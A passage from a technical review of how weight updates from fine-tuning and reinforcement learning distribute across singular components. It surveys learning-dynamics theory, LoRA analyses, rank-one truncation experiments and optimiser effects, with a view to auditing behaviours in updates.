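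Training that runs long enough learns every mode, in whatever order, and W₂W₁ becomes equal to Σyx. For an auditor, the theory's main implication is therefore that the singular components of the learned map are the modes of the data. If training stops early, the weak modes are missing. A hidden layer with too few units has a similar effect, because the network then converges to a rank-truncated version of Σyx that contains only the strongest modes that fit.

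Real networks do not start aligned. For a general start, the equations contain an extra term that pushes apart modes that share hidden directions, until those directions are orthogonal. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks learning 1,000 features for each of 32 items, starting from small random weights, and the learning curves were close to the formula. The curves were also close for a network with a nonlinear function (tanh) at its hidden units, trained on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

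### Gradual rank increase in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) proves a related result for transformers. An attention head uses its four weight matrices in two products, a query-key product that determines which positions the head attends to and a value-output product that determines what it copies from them. If all the weights start at a tiny scale α, training proceeds in stages, each lasting a time proportional to log(1/α). For most of a stage, the error barely changes. Then the rank of one product in one head rises by at most one, the error falls quickly, and the next stage begins.

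The proof needs strong assumptions. Only the attention weights are trained, in infinitely small steps, and no two entries may become active at the same moment. The proof also excludes some common choices, such as the ReLU activation function and error measures under which weights can grow without limit. The most restrictive assumption is that every attention matrix is diagonal. The singular vectors of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, which are orthogonal and fixed before training starts. Separating behaviours depends on which directions training produces, so the theorem can describe when each component becomes active but cannot explain why training would produce one set of directions rather than another.

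In experiments without these assumptions, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained image transformers on three datasets and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam, full matrices and all layers. The stable rank of the change in both products rose gradually and ended low compared with that of the initial weights. When they scaled down the starting weights of an image transformer, the final stable rank was lower and the one-by-one growth was clearer, though both effects were also visible at the default scale.

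All of these models started training from random weights. The experiments also did not test what the network could do after each increase in rank, so each new component might have encoded one skill, part of one, or a mixture of several.

### LoRA and the first gradient

The theory applies naturally to LoRA's update BA, which is a product of two matrices, like W₂W₁, and starts at exactly zero because B does. *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2025) relates LoRA's path to the matrix G that full fine-tuning would follow at its first step.

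Gradient descent changes B in proportion to GAᵀ and A in proportion to BᵀG. B starts at zero, so the first step leaves A unchanged and sets B to ηGA₀ᵀ, where A₀ is the random initial value of A. The columns of B are now combinations of G's output directions, and the paper's first theorem shows that in a linear model they stay in the span of those directions. The second theorem shows that, after enough steps, A's leading input directions lie within a chosen tolerance of the span of G's input directions. This requires that A starts small enough and that LoRA's rank is at least 2r*, where r* is the rank of the required change.

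The theorem requires very small starting entries. For 1,000-dimensional inputs, a tolerance of 0.1 and a G whose strongest component is four times its weakest, they need to be around 10⁻¹⁶, up to a constant and a factor for the size of G. A usual starting range is ±0.03. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations the alignment improved as the starting entries shrank, though training took longer.

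The theorems concern whole subspaces. If G contains flattery and refusal, they place LoRA's update in the plane that the two span, but the update's singular directions could be rotated in any way within that plane. Because the model is linear, LoRA eventually reaches the required change, so the two have the same singular components. Whether these components are behaviours depends on the task, and the theorems require no assumption about this.

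Zhang and colleagues derived a better training method, LoRA-One, which starts A and B from the top singular directions of G and also rescales the gradients. At rank 8 on the language model Llama 2 7B, it beat ordinary LoRA by 6.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 5.4 on programming. In a smaller model, a single full gradient step with no further training beat LoRA on two of five language benchmarks. The first gradient's leading directions evidently carry much of what a task needs. But each run taught only one task, so these experiments could not show two behaviours separating into different singular components.

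*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) takes the pretrained weights into account, analysing LoRA applied to both layers of a two-layer linear network. The LoRA weights first align with the right directions and then grow along them, and a smaller initialization gives a better final fit. The duration of each phase is inversely proportional to σ·σ_W, where σ is the strength of the required change and σ_W is how strongly the pretrained network already uses the same direction. The proof covers only a required change of rank one, which has a single component, so it can't show whether components are learned separately. If the result carried over to several components, a weak one along a direction the network already uses strongly could be learned before a strong one along a direction it uses little.

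### When inputs are correlated

The assumption of whitened inputs does more work than it seems to. Nothing whitens the activations inside a language model, since rescaling each one to a standard length leaves the correlations in place. A small example shows the consequences. Take a single layer trained directly, with two equally frequent behaviours. Flattery's input is (1, 0) and should produce (1, 0). Refusal's input is (0.5, 0.866), which is 60° away, and should produce (0, 1). The first gradient and the finished update are

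```
first gradient       finished update
[1    0    ]         [1  -0.577]
[0.5  0.866]         [0   1.155]
```

The finished update maps each input to exactly its own output. Its singular values are 1.41 and 0.82, so its SVD is unique. But the top component's output direction is (1, −1), flattery minus refusal. Truncated to rank one, the update maps flattery's input to (0.5, −0.5) and refusal's to (−0.5, 0.5). Each input now produces its own behaviour at half strength and also suppresses the other.

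The first gradient has the same two pairs of directions, but their order of strength is reversed. Its top component, with strength 1.22, writes along (1, 1), and the component along (1, −1) has strength 0.71. The component for what the two behaviours share grows faster at first because the inputs overlap, but the component for their difference ends up larger because telling similar inputs apart takes larger weights. Which component is strongest therefore depends on when training stops, and at no point is it flattery or refusal alone.

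Correlated inputs also disturb the order of learning. Networks with small starting weights tend to settle their directions before their error falls noticeably, which is called *silent alignment*. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) reports it in nonlinear networks as long as the data vary roughly equally in all directions. A ReLU network aligned very quickly on whitened data, but on uneven data several timescales appeared and alignment continued for much longer.

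### Starting from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning starts from weights that are not small, so u₀ is larger in the equation for one mode. Suppose pretraining has left both modes with a strength of 1, and fitting the fine-tuning data requires strengths of 5 and 2. The required changes are then 4 and 1, as before. The strong change is half complete after 0.18τ and the weak one after 0.27τ. There is no plateau, and the two changes happen largely at the same time.

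Fully fine-tuning a single linear layer removes the ordering. There is no second matrix to multiply, so the change u in each mode follows τ·du/dt = s − u. Every mode is half learned after τ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ, whatever its strength s.

LoRA on the same layer behaves differently. Its two factors do not start equal, since B is zero and A is not. Saxe and colleagues' equations keep a² − b² constant, so if c is the starting value of a², the learned strength follows

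τ·du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) × (s − u)

When c is much smaller than s, this soon reduces to the earlier equation, 2u(s − u), and the modes are learned one at a time. When c is much larger than s, it reduces to c(s − u), and the modes are learned together. With rank 16, 1,000-dimensional inputs and the usual random initialization, c is about 0.005 for any one input direction.

| Set-up, with required changes of 4 and 1 | Strong change half complete | Weak change half complete | Weak change's progress when the strong one is halfway |
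|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network from near zero | 1.04τ | 3.45τ | 1% |
| Two-layer network from pretrained strengths of 1 | 0.18τ | 0.27τ | 34% |
| One layer, full fine-tuning | 0.69τ | 0.69τ | 50% |
| One layer, LoRA of rank 16 | 1.0τ | 3.3τ | 1% |

So LoRA fits the theory better than full fine-tuning if the required changes are much larger than c. Real updates are often small, and the ordering would fade for changes of around 0.005. The table also assumes that the modes start in orthogonal hidden directions. LoRA's random A makes them only roughly orthogonal, since two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in magnitude. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) notes that no exact solution is known for LoRA's standard start. The equations split into one per singular value only if A and B start along suitable singular vectors.

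Some theories also cover full fine-tuning in linear networks. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves two-layer networks exactly from a range of starting weights and applies the solution to fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) covers networks of any depth, but requires the weights to have been near zero, or similarly balanced across layers, before pretraining.

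In practice, LoRA's singular directions keep moving during training. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked rank-16 updates of eight Llama and Qwen models trained on mathematics problems. The space spanned by the update's singular vectors overlapped less and less with the space at step 5, and when B started at zero, most of this change was on the output side. Under LoRA-One's first theorem, that side stays within the output directions of the first gradient. The two results are compatible only if the first gradient has many more than 16 useful directions, so that the update can rotate among them, or if the linear model misses something important.

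The training method mattered as well as what was being taught. At small learning rates, reinforcement learning rotated the directions much faster than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning also concentrated the update in fewer components at every learning rate, whereas supervised fine-tuning spread it out at moderate ones. Liu and colleagues traced both differences to one step in their reinforcement learning algorithm, which subtracts the average score for a prompt from the score of each answer. They compared two runs that used the same stored answers but subtracted the average in only one. That run behaved like reinforcement learning, and the other like supervised fine-tuning. The components of ΔW therefore depend partly on how the training algorithm weights its examples.

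The rank of the final weight update may also be a poor guide to how the update developed during training. In *Mode Dynamics* (2026), the update to a network's output layer had a similar effective dimension across tasks, but the number of directions that carried behavioural change during training differed between tasks.

### Nonlinear networks and other optimisers

Researchers only partly know how far stage-wise learning extends beyond linear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports proofs for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks with specific training data, but says that showing it throughout training in deeper networks "remains an open problem". *LoRA-One* extends part of its theory to a layer with a ReLU, but there LoRA starts from the singular directions of the gradient, so the initialization sets the alignment.

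Some experiments suggest that results for linear networks are still a good guide to nonlinear ones. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a nonlinear image classifier on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. They then tested the network on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits, to see which cue it relied on. With stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on shape alone for a long time before it began to use the pixel. Its reliance on the two cues rose and fell much as it would if each cue corresponded to a singular value in a linear network.

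Muon, a recent optimiser used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, sets every nonzero singular value of each step to approximately 1. When trained with Muon, the network picked up the pixel much earlier and ended up relying on it more than on the digit. In linear networks, a simplified version of Muon learns all modes at the same speed, so the weaker ones reach their final strength first. Until then, the modes have equal strength, so the SVD can return any mixture of them. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) derives, for linear networks with whitened data, that Muon learns modes together when each step uses all the data, but that the noise from small batches makes it learn them one by one.

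### Updates in the pretrained model's own directions

A pretrained matrix has singular components of its own, and an update can be written in terms of them. If W = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ is the pretrained matrix's SVD, with singular vectors in the columns of U₀ and V₀, then

P = U₀ᵀ·ΔW·V₀

is a table of how the update uses the pretrained directions. A diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens an existing component. An off-diagonal entry connects the input direction of one component to the output direction of another. When W is not square, a further part of ΔW can lie outside the table, along directions that W ignores.

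This matters for the theory because Xu and colleagues assume that the required change has the same singular vectors as the pretrained network. Such a change is purely diagonal in P, and the update's singular components would be those of the pretrained model with new strengths. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested what the diagonal contributes by deleting it from every update that further training had made to language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then measured the average score on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's.

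The exception was a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Deleting the diagonal part lowered its score by 20.3 points, and its answers backtracked repeatedly, with the word "Wait" appearing an average of 172 times per answer instead of 46. In most of the other cases, the diagonal part was so small that deleting an equally large random part also did little harm. In one case with a larger diagonal part, deleting it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while deleting an equally large random part lowered it by 15.2. This suggests that the useful changes were mostly new connections between existing directions, or new directions. Such an update can still have clean singular components, but theories that assume shared singular vectors do not describe it.

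Yu and colleagues found that in some matrices where the update was as large as the pretrained weights, the leading singular vectors of ΔW aligned strongly with those of W. They also swapped up to 30 leading singular vectors of the full weights between versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned on different tasks, which hardly reduced performance. Fine-tuning on random labels changed the singular vectors substantially, so whether gradient descent preserves them depends on the task.

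That reuse makes separation less likely, because updates for unrelated tasks are more likely to overlap if they read and write along the same inherited directions than if each task builds its own. These directions also matter in practice. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding a penalty for changes within the leading pretrained directions reduced the loss of abilities that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

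Comparisons of successive training stages give the separation hypothesis some support. Qi and colleagues compared the off-diagonal parts of the weight updates from a supervised stage and from the reinforcement learning that followed it. These were nearly orthogonal, though in half of the 12 sequences the cosine was slightly but significantly negative, as if the later stage had partly undone the earlier one. The later update was between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the two stages combined, so ranking by strength would tend to put the supervised stage first. However, a near-zero cosine between whole matrices does not establish that the updates are geometrically separate.

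### From modes of the data to behaviours

Even if every assumption holds, the theory describes how a network learns modes of the data, which need not match behaviours. Suppose the inputs for flattery and refusal are orthogonal, and both answers should be warm. If the three output coordinates stand for warmth, praise and declining, flattery's target is (1, 1, 0) and refusal's is (1, 0, 1). The two modes have strengths of √3 ≈ 1.73 and 1. The stronger mode gives (1, 0.5, 0.5) for either input, and the weaker one adds (0, 0.5, −0.5) for flattery and subtracts it for refusal. A network that learns one mode at a time therefore first gives both prompts the same warm answer, with equal parts praise and declining, and only later learns which prompt calls for which.

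Saxe and colleagues used data of this kind, with 32 items from a branching tree in which neighbouring items shared most of their features. Linear networks learn the broad distinctions in such data before the fine ones, somewhat as infants do. The strongest modes describe large groups of items, and each item is spread over several modes.

The same bias toward shared structure can make whole tasks share components. In another of Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, a linear network connected seven input sources to seven output channels through a shared hidden layer, and had to learn the same four-way mapping for every source-channel pairing. They trained it on only some of the pairings. With stochastic gradient descent, the hidden layer's matrix ended up with a rank of about four, the dimension of the mapping. Every pairing used the same four components, so an auditor who expected one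 component per pairing would have been wrong. The network also handled pairings it had never seen. With the simplified Muon, the rank was much higher and the network failed on unseen pairings.

Modes and skills do coincide when the skills have nothing in common. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied a network learning five puzzles. For each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a long string of bits was even or odd, and separate control bits indicated which puzzle to solve. In their model, each skill's strength follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode, at a speed proportional to how often the skill appears in the data. The second skill appeared about a third as often as the first, so it should grow about a third as fast. After fitting one constant to a network learning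 a single skill, they could use the model to predict when a nonlinear two-layer network would learn all five. A similar prediction worked for a transformer.

The skills in this experiment never interact, because no input requires more than one of them. Nam and colleagues also measured each skill by how well the network's output matched the right answers, without examining its weight matrices. So distinct behaviours can be learned one at a time, in a predictable order, whether or not each has its own singular component.

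## When one singular component dominates the update

An update is concentrated if a few of its singular components produce most of its effect, and separated if each component has a different effect. Neither property implies the other, so the stable ranks between 1 and 2 that prompted the auditing experiment are evidence only of concentration.

In the earlier example with behaviours 60° apart, the top component accounts for 93% of the update's squared size, giving a stable rank of 1.07. Yet that component alone preserves most of both flattery and refusal. In the example with orthogonal behaviours of strengths 2.1 and 1.9, each behaviour has its own component, but the top one accounts for only 55% of the squared size.

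A singular component can dominate an update in size, measured by its share of the squared singular values, or in effect, measured by how much of the trained model's performance remains when the update is truncated to that component. In the best-known case, from reinforcement learning, the component dominates in effect but not in size.

### Rank-one dominance after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined the resulting weight updates in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. Their main experiment covered eight models and five algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and DAPO), which differ mainly in how they turn scores into probability changes. They used full fine-tuning,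 which does not force updates to have low rank. They also studied supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, for comparison.

Like the auditing researchers, they truncated each ΔW to rank one and added the result to the base matrix, but they first enlarged the top component to the norm of the whole update:

W_rank-1 = W_base + α·σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where α = ‖ΔW‖/σ₁

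Here ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so α is the square root of the stable rank. The more spread out an update is, the more this procedure enlarges its top component.

After reinforcement learning, the rank-one models reached on average 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained models. With RLOO, GRPO and DAPO, they sometimes did better. They lagged slightly early in training but caught up later.

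Other training methods did not produce a similar result. The table gives Cai and colleagues' figures for five methods. Accuracy is measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and shown as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. In online distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher on answers the student wrote. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

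| Training method | Average norm of ΔW | Top component's share of the norm | Accuracy with top component only | Accuracy with strongest 90% of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.8% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.3% |

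These percentages are ratios of accuracies, not shares of the improvement. A DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base that was only 5% complete scored 62.25 on MATH-500, which is 77% of the finished model's 80.95. So an update that did very little could still get a fairly high ratio on this benchmark. AIME 2024, a harder competition, is a stricter test because the same checkpoint scored 7.5 there, which is 26% of the finished model's 28.54.

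The 2.5% for supervised fine-tuning must mean that the truncated update damaged the model, not just that the top component failed to carry the new skill. That model also started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which could almost certainly solve far more than 2.5% of the problems before fine-tuning. An obvious possible cause is the enlargement of the top component. Its 7.7% share implies that the procedure made it about 13 times larger, in an update that was already a thousand times the size of DAPO's.

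Enlargement can't be the whole explanation, though. Keeping the strongest 90% of components requires almost no enlargement, and accuracy still fell by more than half. This is surprising, given that Sun and Troitskii removed the weak components from classification models and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Long chains of reasoning may be more fragile than classification, since one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

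In the table, accuracy with the top component alone falls steadily as the norm of the update rises. Accuracy is less closely related to the top component's share, since offline distillation has the second-largest share but the lowest accuracy. The difference between reinforcement learning and the other methods may therefore be due as much to the size of the updates as to how concentrated they are in the top component. The table can't establish this, because it covers only five methods, applied to several different base models.

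The update is not very concentrated in its top component. That component's 19.3% share of the norm is about 3.7% of the squared norm, which implies a stable rank of around 27. The update to Altaf's small model, which was fine-tuned on instructions without reinforcement learning, had 4.2% of its squared norm in the top component.

The 99% result shows that an enlarged top component can replace the whole update, but not that the component produces 99% of the reasoning gains in the trained model, where it has its natural size. Cai and colleagues varied the component's size and found that performance rose quickly and then levelled off, with a peak at about 0.7 of the full update's norm. That is still more than three times the component's natural size. A follow-up discussed in the next sections found that the component is too small to have much effect without enlargement. The other components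 must therefore contribute to the trained model's reasoning gains.

### Orthogonal components that improve the same ability

Cai and colleagues also tested other singular components one at a time. The top component gave the best results, and components with smaller singular values performed worse. But several other large components, each orthogonal to the top one, also improved reasoning substantially. Cai and colleagues concluded that these components are functionally aligned and reflect a "unified reasoning-enhancement pattern".

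The separation hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite. If each component held its own behaviour, the second and third should have done something other than improve reasoning. An auditor who examined the components one by one would have to give several the same label. Removing the reasoning gains would probably require deleting all of them, because the components left after deleting the top one could still produce much of the improvement.

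A single component can also carry improvements on very different tasks. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base learned Kuhn poker, a much simplified form of poker, by playing against itself. Its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% early in training to 65%, while its accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 45% to 77%. With only the top component of each matrix's update, the model still reached a 62% win rate and 77% on MATH-500. The two improvements may have a common cause, such as a habit of working through a problem before answering. If so, it is debatable whether they are two behaviours.

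Evidence on how the rank-one models write supports a common cause. Cai and colleagues fed the trained model's reasoning to the base model, token by token, and recorded where the base model gave a different token a higher probability. After reinforcement learning there were few such places, and many were at the start of an answer, with words like "Alright", or at turning points, with words like "But" and "Wait". When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's answer, its accuracy came close to that of the full update.

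The top component may work like a switch that turns on a way of reasoning the base model had already learned. A switch needs very little capacity, which would also fit the finding that LoRA with r = 1 can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. This would explain why so few directions are enough without assuming that training sorts behaviours into components.

The top component is predictable as well. Cai and colleagues found that its output direction in each matrix moved along a nearly straight line and closely tracked the model's accuracy (average R² of 0.914). Extrapolating from the first 40% of a DAPO run gave an average score of 53.31 over six benchmarks, compared with 46.30 for the model at that point and 53.38 after full training. The fit used accuracy on MATH-500, so the method requires knowing in advance which ability to measure.

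### Why reinforcement learning might favour a few directions

Cai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs few directions because the model trains on its own answers. Such training tends to find solutions that change the model's output probabilities as little as possible, so it strengthens behaviour the model already has. Limiting the size of each step has a similar effect. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) cites the same bias towards small changes as a possible reason for low-rank updates. The intermediate results for online distillation and DPO are consistent with this explanation, since online distillation uses the model's own answers and DPO limits how far the output probabilities can move.

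*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) supports rank-one dominance with a different argument, that the gradient is an average of the rank-one matrices δxᵀ contributed by the tokens. But this is equally true of supervised fine-tuning, and such an average can have any rank, so the argument cannot explain why RLVR and supervised fine-tuning differ. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, subtracting the average score was enough to concentrate a LoRA update. That comparison is more informative because both runs used the same stored answers.

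### Periodic rank-one substitution

If the top component is enough after training, the others may be unnecessary during training too. Ye and colleagues tested this with periodic rank-one substitution. They trained a model with GRPO for ten steps, computed the SVD of its accumulated update, and replaced that update with its top component alone. They then trained for another ten steps from there and repeated the substitution. They did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

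Ordinary GRPO reached clearly higher rewards during training, but the two methods differed only marginally on held-out test problems. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, meaning that the discarded components raise the score on the training problems without helping on new ones.

On that reading, the update does separate behaviours in a sense, with transferable skill in the top component and adaptation to the training set in the rest. But the procedure affects what it measures, because it removes everything outside the top component every ten steps, so the model can only make lasting progress within that component. The result is good evidence that a rank-one update can hold the skill, but weaker evidence that ordinary training puts the skill in the top component and the overfitting in the others.

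### What happens to other abilities

The models trained with periodic substitution also did worse on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. To check whether the repeated substitution caused this, Ye and colleagues took five models and extracted the enlarged top component only once, after training. They measured instruction following (IF-Eval), knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety. Each cell gives the score before and after extraction.

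| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

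In the first four models, 15 of the 16 scores fell. The reported uncertainty is about one to two points per score, so a single drop is weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the top component holds the reasoning ability, while the remaining components maintain safety, knowledge and instruction following. If that were right, it would be the best evidence so far that different components have different functions.

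A rival explanation is that the enlarged top component damages these abilities and the remaining components hold none of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 78.3 on SafetyBench without any update, so its safety knowledge is in the base weights, which extraction leaves in place. If extraction only removed what the weaker components had added, the score should have ended up near 78. It fell to 73.2, below both the base model and the trained one, so adding the enlarged component must have done harm.

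The drops are also similar in size. Across the first four models, every loss on the two knowledge tests and SafetyBench was between 2.6 and 4.5 points. General damage would more naturally produce this pattern than the loss of several separate abilities, because different training runs would presumably have stored those abilities in different amounts.

The reading of Ye and colleagues and general damage explain the MMLU-Pro scores equally well. The base model scored 45.0, training raised this to 52.9, and extraction lowered it to 49.6. The model lost part of what it had gained in training, which fits their reading, but the loss of 3.4 points is about the same as on the other tests.

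A third possibility is that the top component might be harmful even at its natural size, with the weaker components cancelling the harm in the trained model. The weaker components would then protect safety without storing it. Testing a model with only the top component, at its natural size, would distinguish this from damage caused by enlarging that component. If the model's SafetyBench score stayed near 78, the enlargement would be the cause. Ye and colleagues do not report a score for such a model.

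The Llama model is the exception, with large gains in knowledge and safety after extraction. It is also the only one of the five not trained purely with reinforcement learning. It went through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then more supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning had made the model forget things and that extraction undid some of the forgetting. If so, the weaker components were mostly harmful, the opposite of their supposed role in the other four models. It is also unclear whether the Llama model's reasoning survived. If it did not, extraction may mainly have moved the model back towards its starting point.

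This exception is hard to reconcile with the earlier results on supervised fine-tuning, where the same kind of extraction left a model able to solve almost no problems. The two models differ in their base model, their data and probably the size of their updates, and any of these differences could contribute to the conflicting results.

### Updates that are spread out

Ye and colleagues found one large singular value in nearly all the matrices they examined, followed by a rapid drop and then a long, slowly declining tail that accounts for almost all of the matrix's squared size. Other updates are also spread across many components.

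Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs, using rewards of varying strictness. A loose reward accepted any program that passed tests with small inputs, so slow programs could succeed, while a strict one required passing tests of every size. On hard problems, 17.3% of programs ran out of time or memory after training with a fairly loose reward, compared with 8.7% after training with the strictest. The share of wrong programs was higher with the strictest reward, at 49.0% compared with 37.5%.

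Adding more or less of the difference between the weights of a loosely trained and a strictly trained model controlled this trade-off. It shifted the output smoothly from slow programs towards wrong ones, even somewhat beyond the range of the two trained models. Yet the ten strongest singular components accounted for only 10–19% of the difference's squared size, and even the strongest fifth did not reach 80% in any type of matrix. Evidently, one adjustable behaviour can correspond to a weight difference spread over hundreds of components.

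This does not contradict rank-one dominance. The matrix is the difference between two trained models, so anything that both runs learned cancels out, including a shared top component for reasoning. The measurement is also of size, and the DAPO updates were not concentrated by size either. A few components might still control the trade-off, but only a truncation test could show this.

Zheng and colleagues tested layers in this way, by exchanging them between the two models. The squared change was almost equal in nearly all of the 64 layers, but exchanging the middle 32 reproduced the whole shift in behaviour, while exchanging the first 16 and the last 16 had almost no effect. Since changes of similar size had such different effects across layers, a component's singular value may also be a poor guide to its importance.

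*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines two models specialised for medicine, including HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which was made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Effective rank equals k when k components are equally strong. For this model's update, it averaged 478 in the attention matrices and 1,522 in the feed-forward matrices.

The same work shows that part of an update can reproduce a behaviour without being special. The feed-forward part alone gave 102% of the medical improvement, but random subsets of the update with the same number of parameters gave 112% on average, and random subsets with the same squared size gave 110%. The feed-forward part did well largely because it made up most of the update. For an enlarged top component, the matching control would be a random rank-one matrix of the same norm. The other singular components Cai and colleagues tested are a partial control, and several of them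 passed.

One result that seems to show concentration in supervised fine-tuning concerns the whole weight matrices rather than the update. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and compared the matrices' singular values before and after. The largest had grown and the rest had hardly changed, so the researchers inferred that the new knowledge occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

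The spectrum of W cannot establish that one singular component dominates ΔW. Weyl's inequality limits the change in each singular value of W to at most σ₁(ΔW), the largest singular value of ΔW. If the largest singular value of W grows by some amount, ΔW must therefore have at least one component at least that strong, but it could have many others. An update spread across many components may barely change the rest of the spectrum. For example, if W is noise-like and ΔW is random noise with 5% of its norm, the singular values are multiplied by about √(1 + 0.05²), an increase of about 0.1%.

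Si and colleagues also report that the top singular vectors after fine-tuning were nearly orthogonal to those before it, whereas Yu and colleagues found that the leading ones hardly changed. The method of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. Si and colleagues compared vectors with the same rank number, so two components that swapped ranks would count as completely changed.

### How the optimiser shapes the spectrum

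The spectrum of an update also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The clearest example is Muon, which equalises the singular values of each step. It works from a decaying sum B of the gradients G, not from the latest gradient alone:

B_t = μB_{t−1} + G_t = USVᵀ, and W_{t+1} = W_t − η·UVᵀ

Here S holds the singular values, which the step leaves out. The coefficient μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and η is the learning rate. In practice, a short iterative calculation approximates UVᵀ without a full SVD.

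Suppose the accumulated gradient contains two components at right angles, flattery with strength 3 and refusal with strength 1. Gradient descent keeps this ratio in its step, so the flattery component has 90% of the step's squared size. Muon makes the two strengths equal, so each component has 50%. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose gradient has full rank, each component of Muon's step has 0.1%, however dominant one of them was in the gradient.

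Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared the weights that Muon and Adam produce. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model from scratch with each optimizer, using ten random seeds. Muon's weights had flatter spectra from the start of training on four measures, including the effective rank and the share of the ten strongest components. Adam's spectra varied much more during training and between seeds.

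They also proved that the optimizer affects how evenly a single layer learns facts that appear at different frequencies, when each fact has its own orthogonal input and output directions. In one example, there are 1,000 facts, 80% of the data is about 200 of them, and a single training step is large enough to give the best-learned fact a probability of 0.9. Gradient descent then gives the worst-learned fact a probability of about 0.002, up to a constant factor, which is barely above the 0.001 of random guessing. Muon gives it a probability close to 0.9. Adam, simplified to keep only the sign of each gradient entry, can learn the facts as evenly as Muon or quite unevenly, depending on which coordinates the facts' directions use.

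In this setting, a component's strength under gradient descent mostly reflects how often a fact appears in the data. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, which removes that information and makes blind recovery harder. The facts are equally distinct under both optimizers.

These results concern training from scratch and a one-layer model, so they don't show how flat a fine-tuning update would be. Flat steps can still add up to a concentrated update. After 100 steps, a direction that recurs with the same sign in every step has a strength of 100η, while one whose sign varies at random typically has about 10η. Muon might leave a clear top component if the training data push consistently in one direction. But if the data push consistently in several directions, Muon would give them similar strengths, even if one behaviour were far more common in the data.

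## Superposition: more stored items than singular components

Most of the theory predicting that networks learn one singular component at a time describes linear networks, which gain nothing by storing more items than they have dimensions. Nonlinear networks can store more items than they have dimensions by placing them along directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. Singular components must be at right angles to each other, so they cannot match these directions one for one. This is the main theoretical argument against expecting each behaviour to have its own component.

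### Superposition in activations

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input x was a list of features, and each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the features into a smaller number of hidden values, Wx, and then reconstruct the list:

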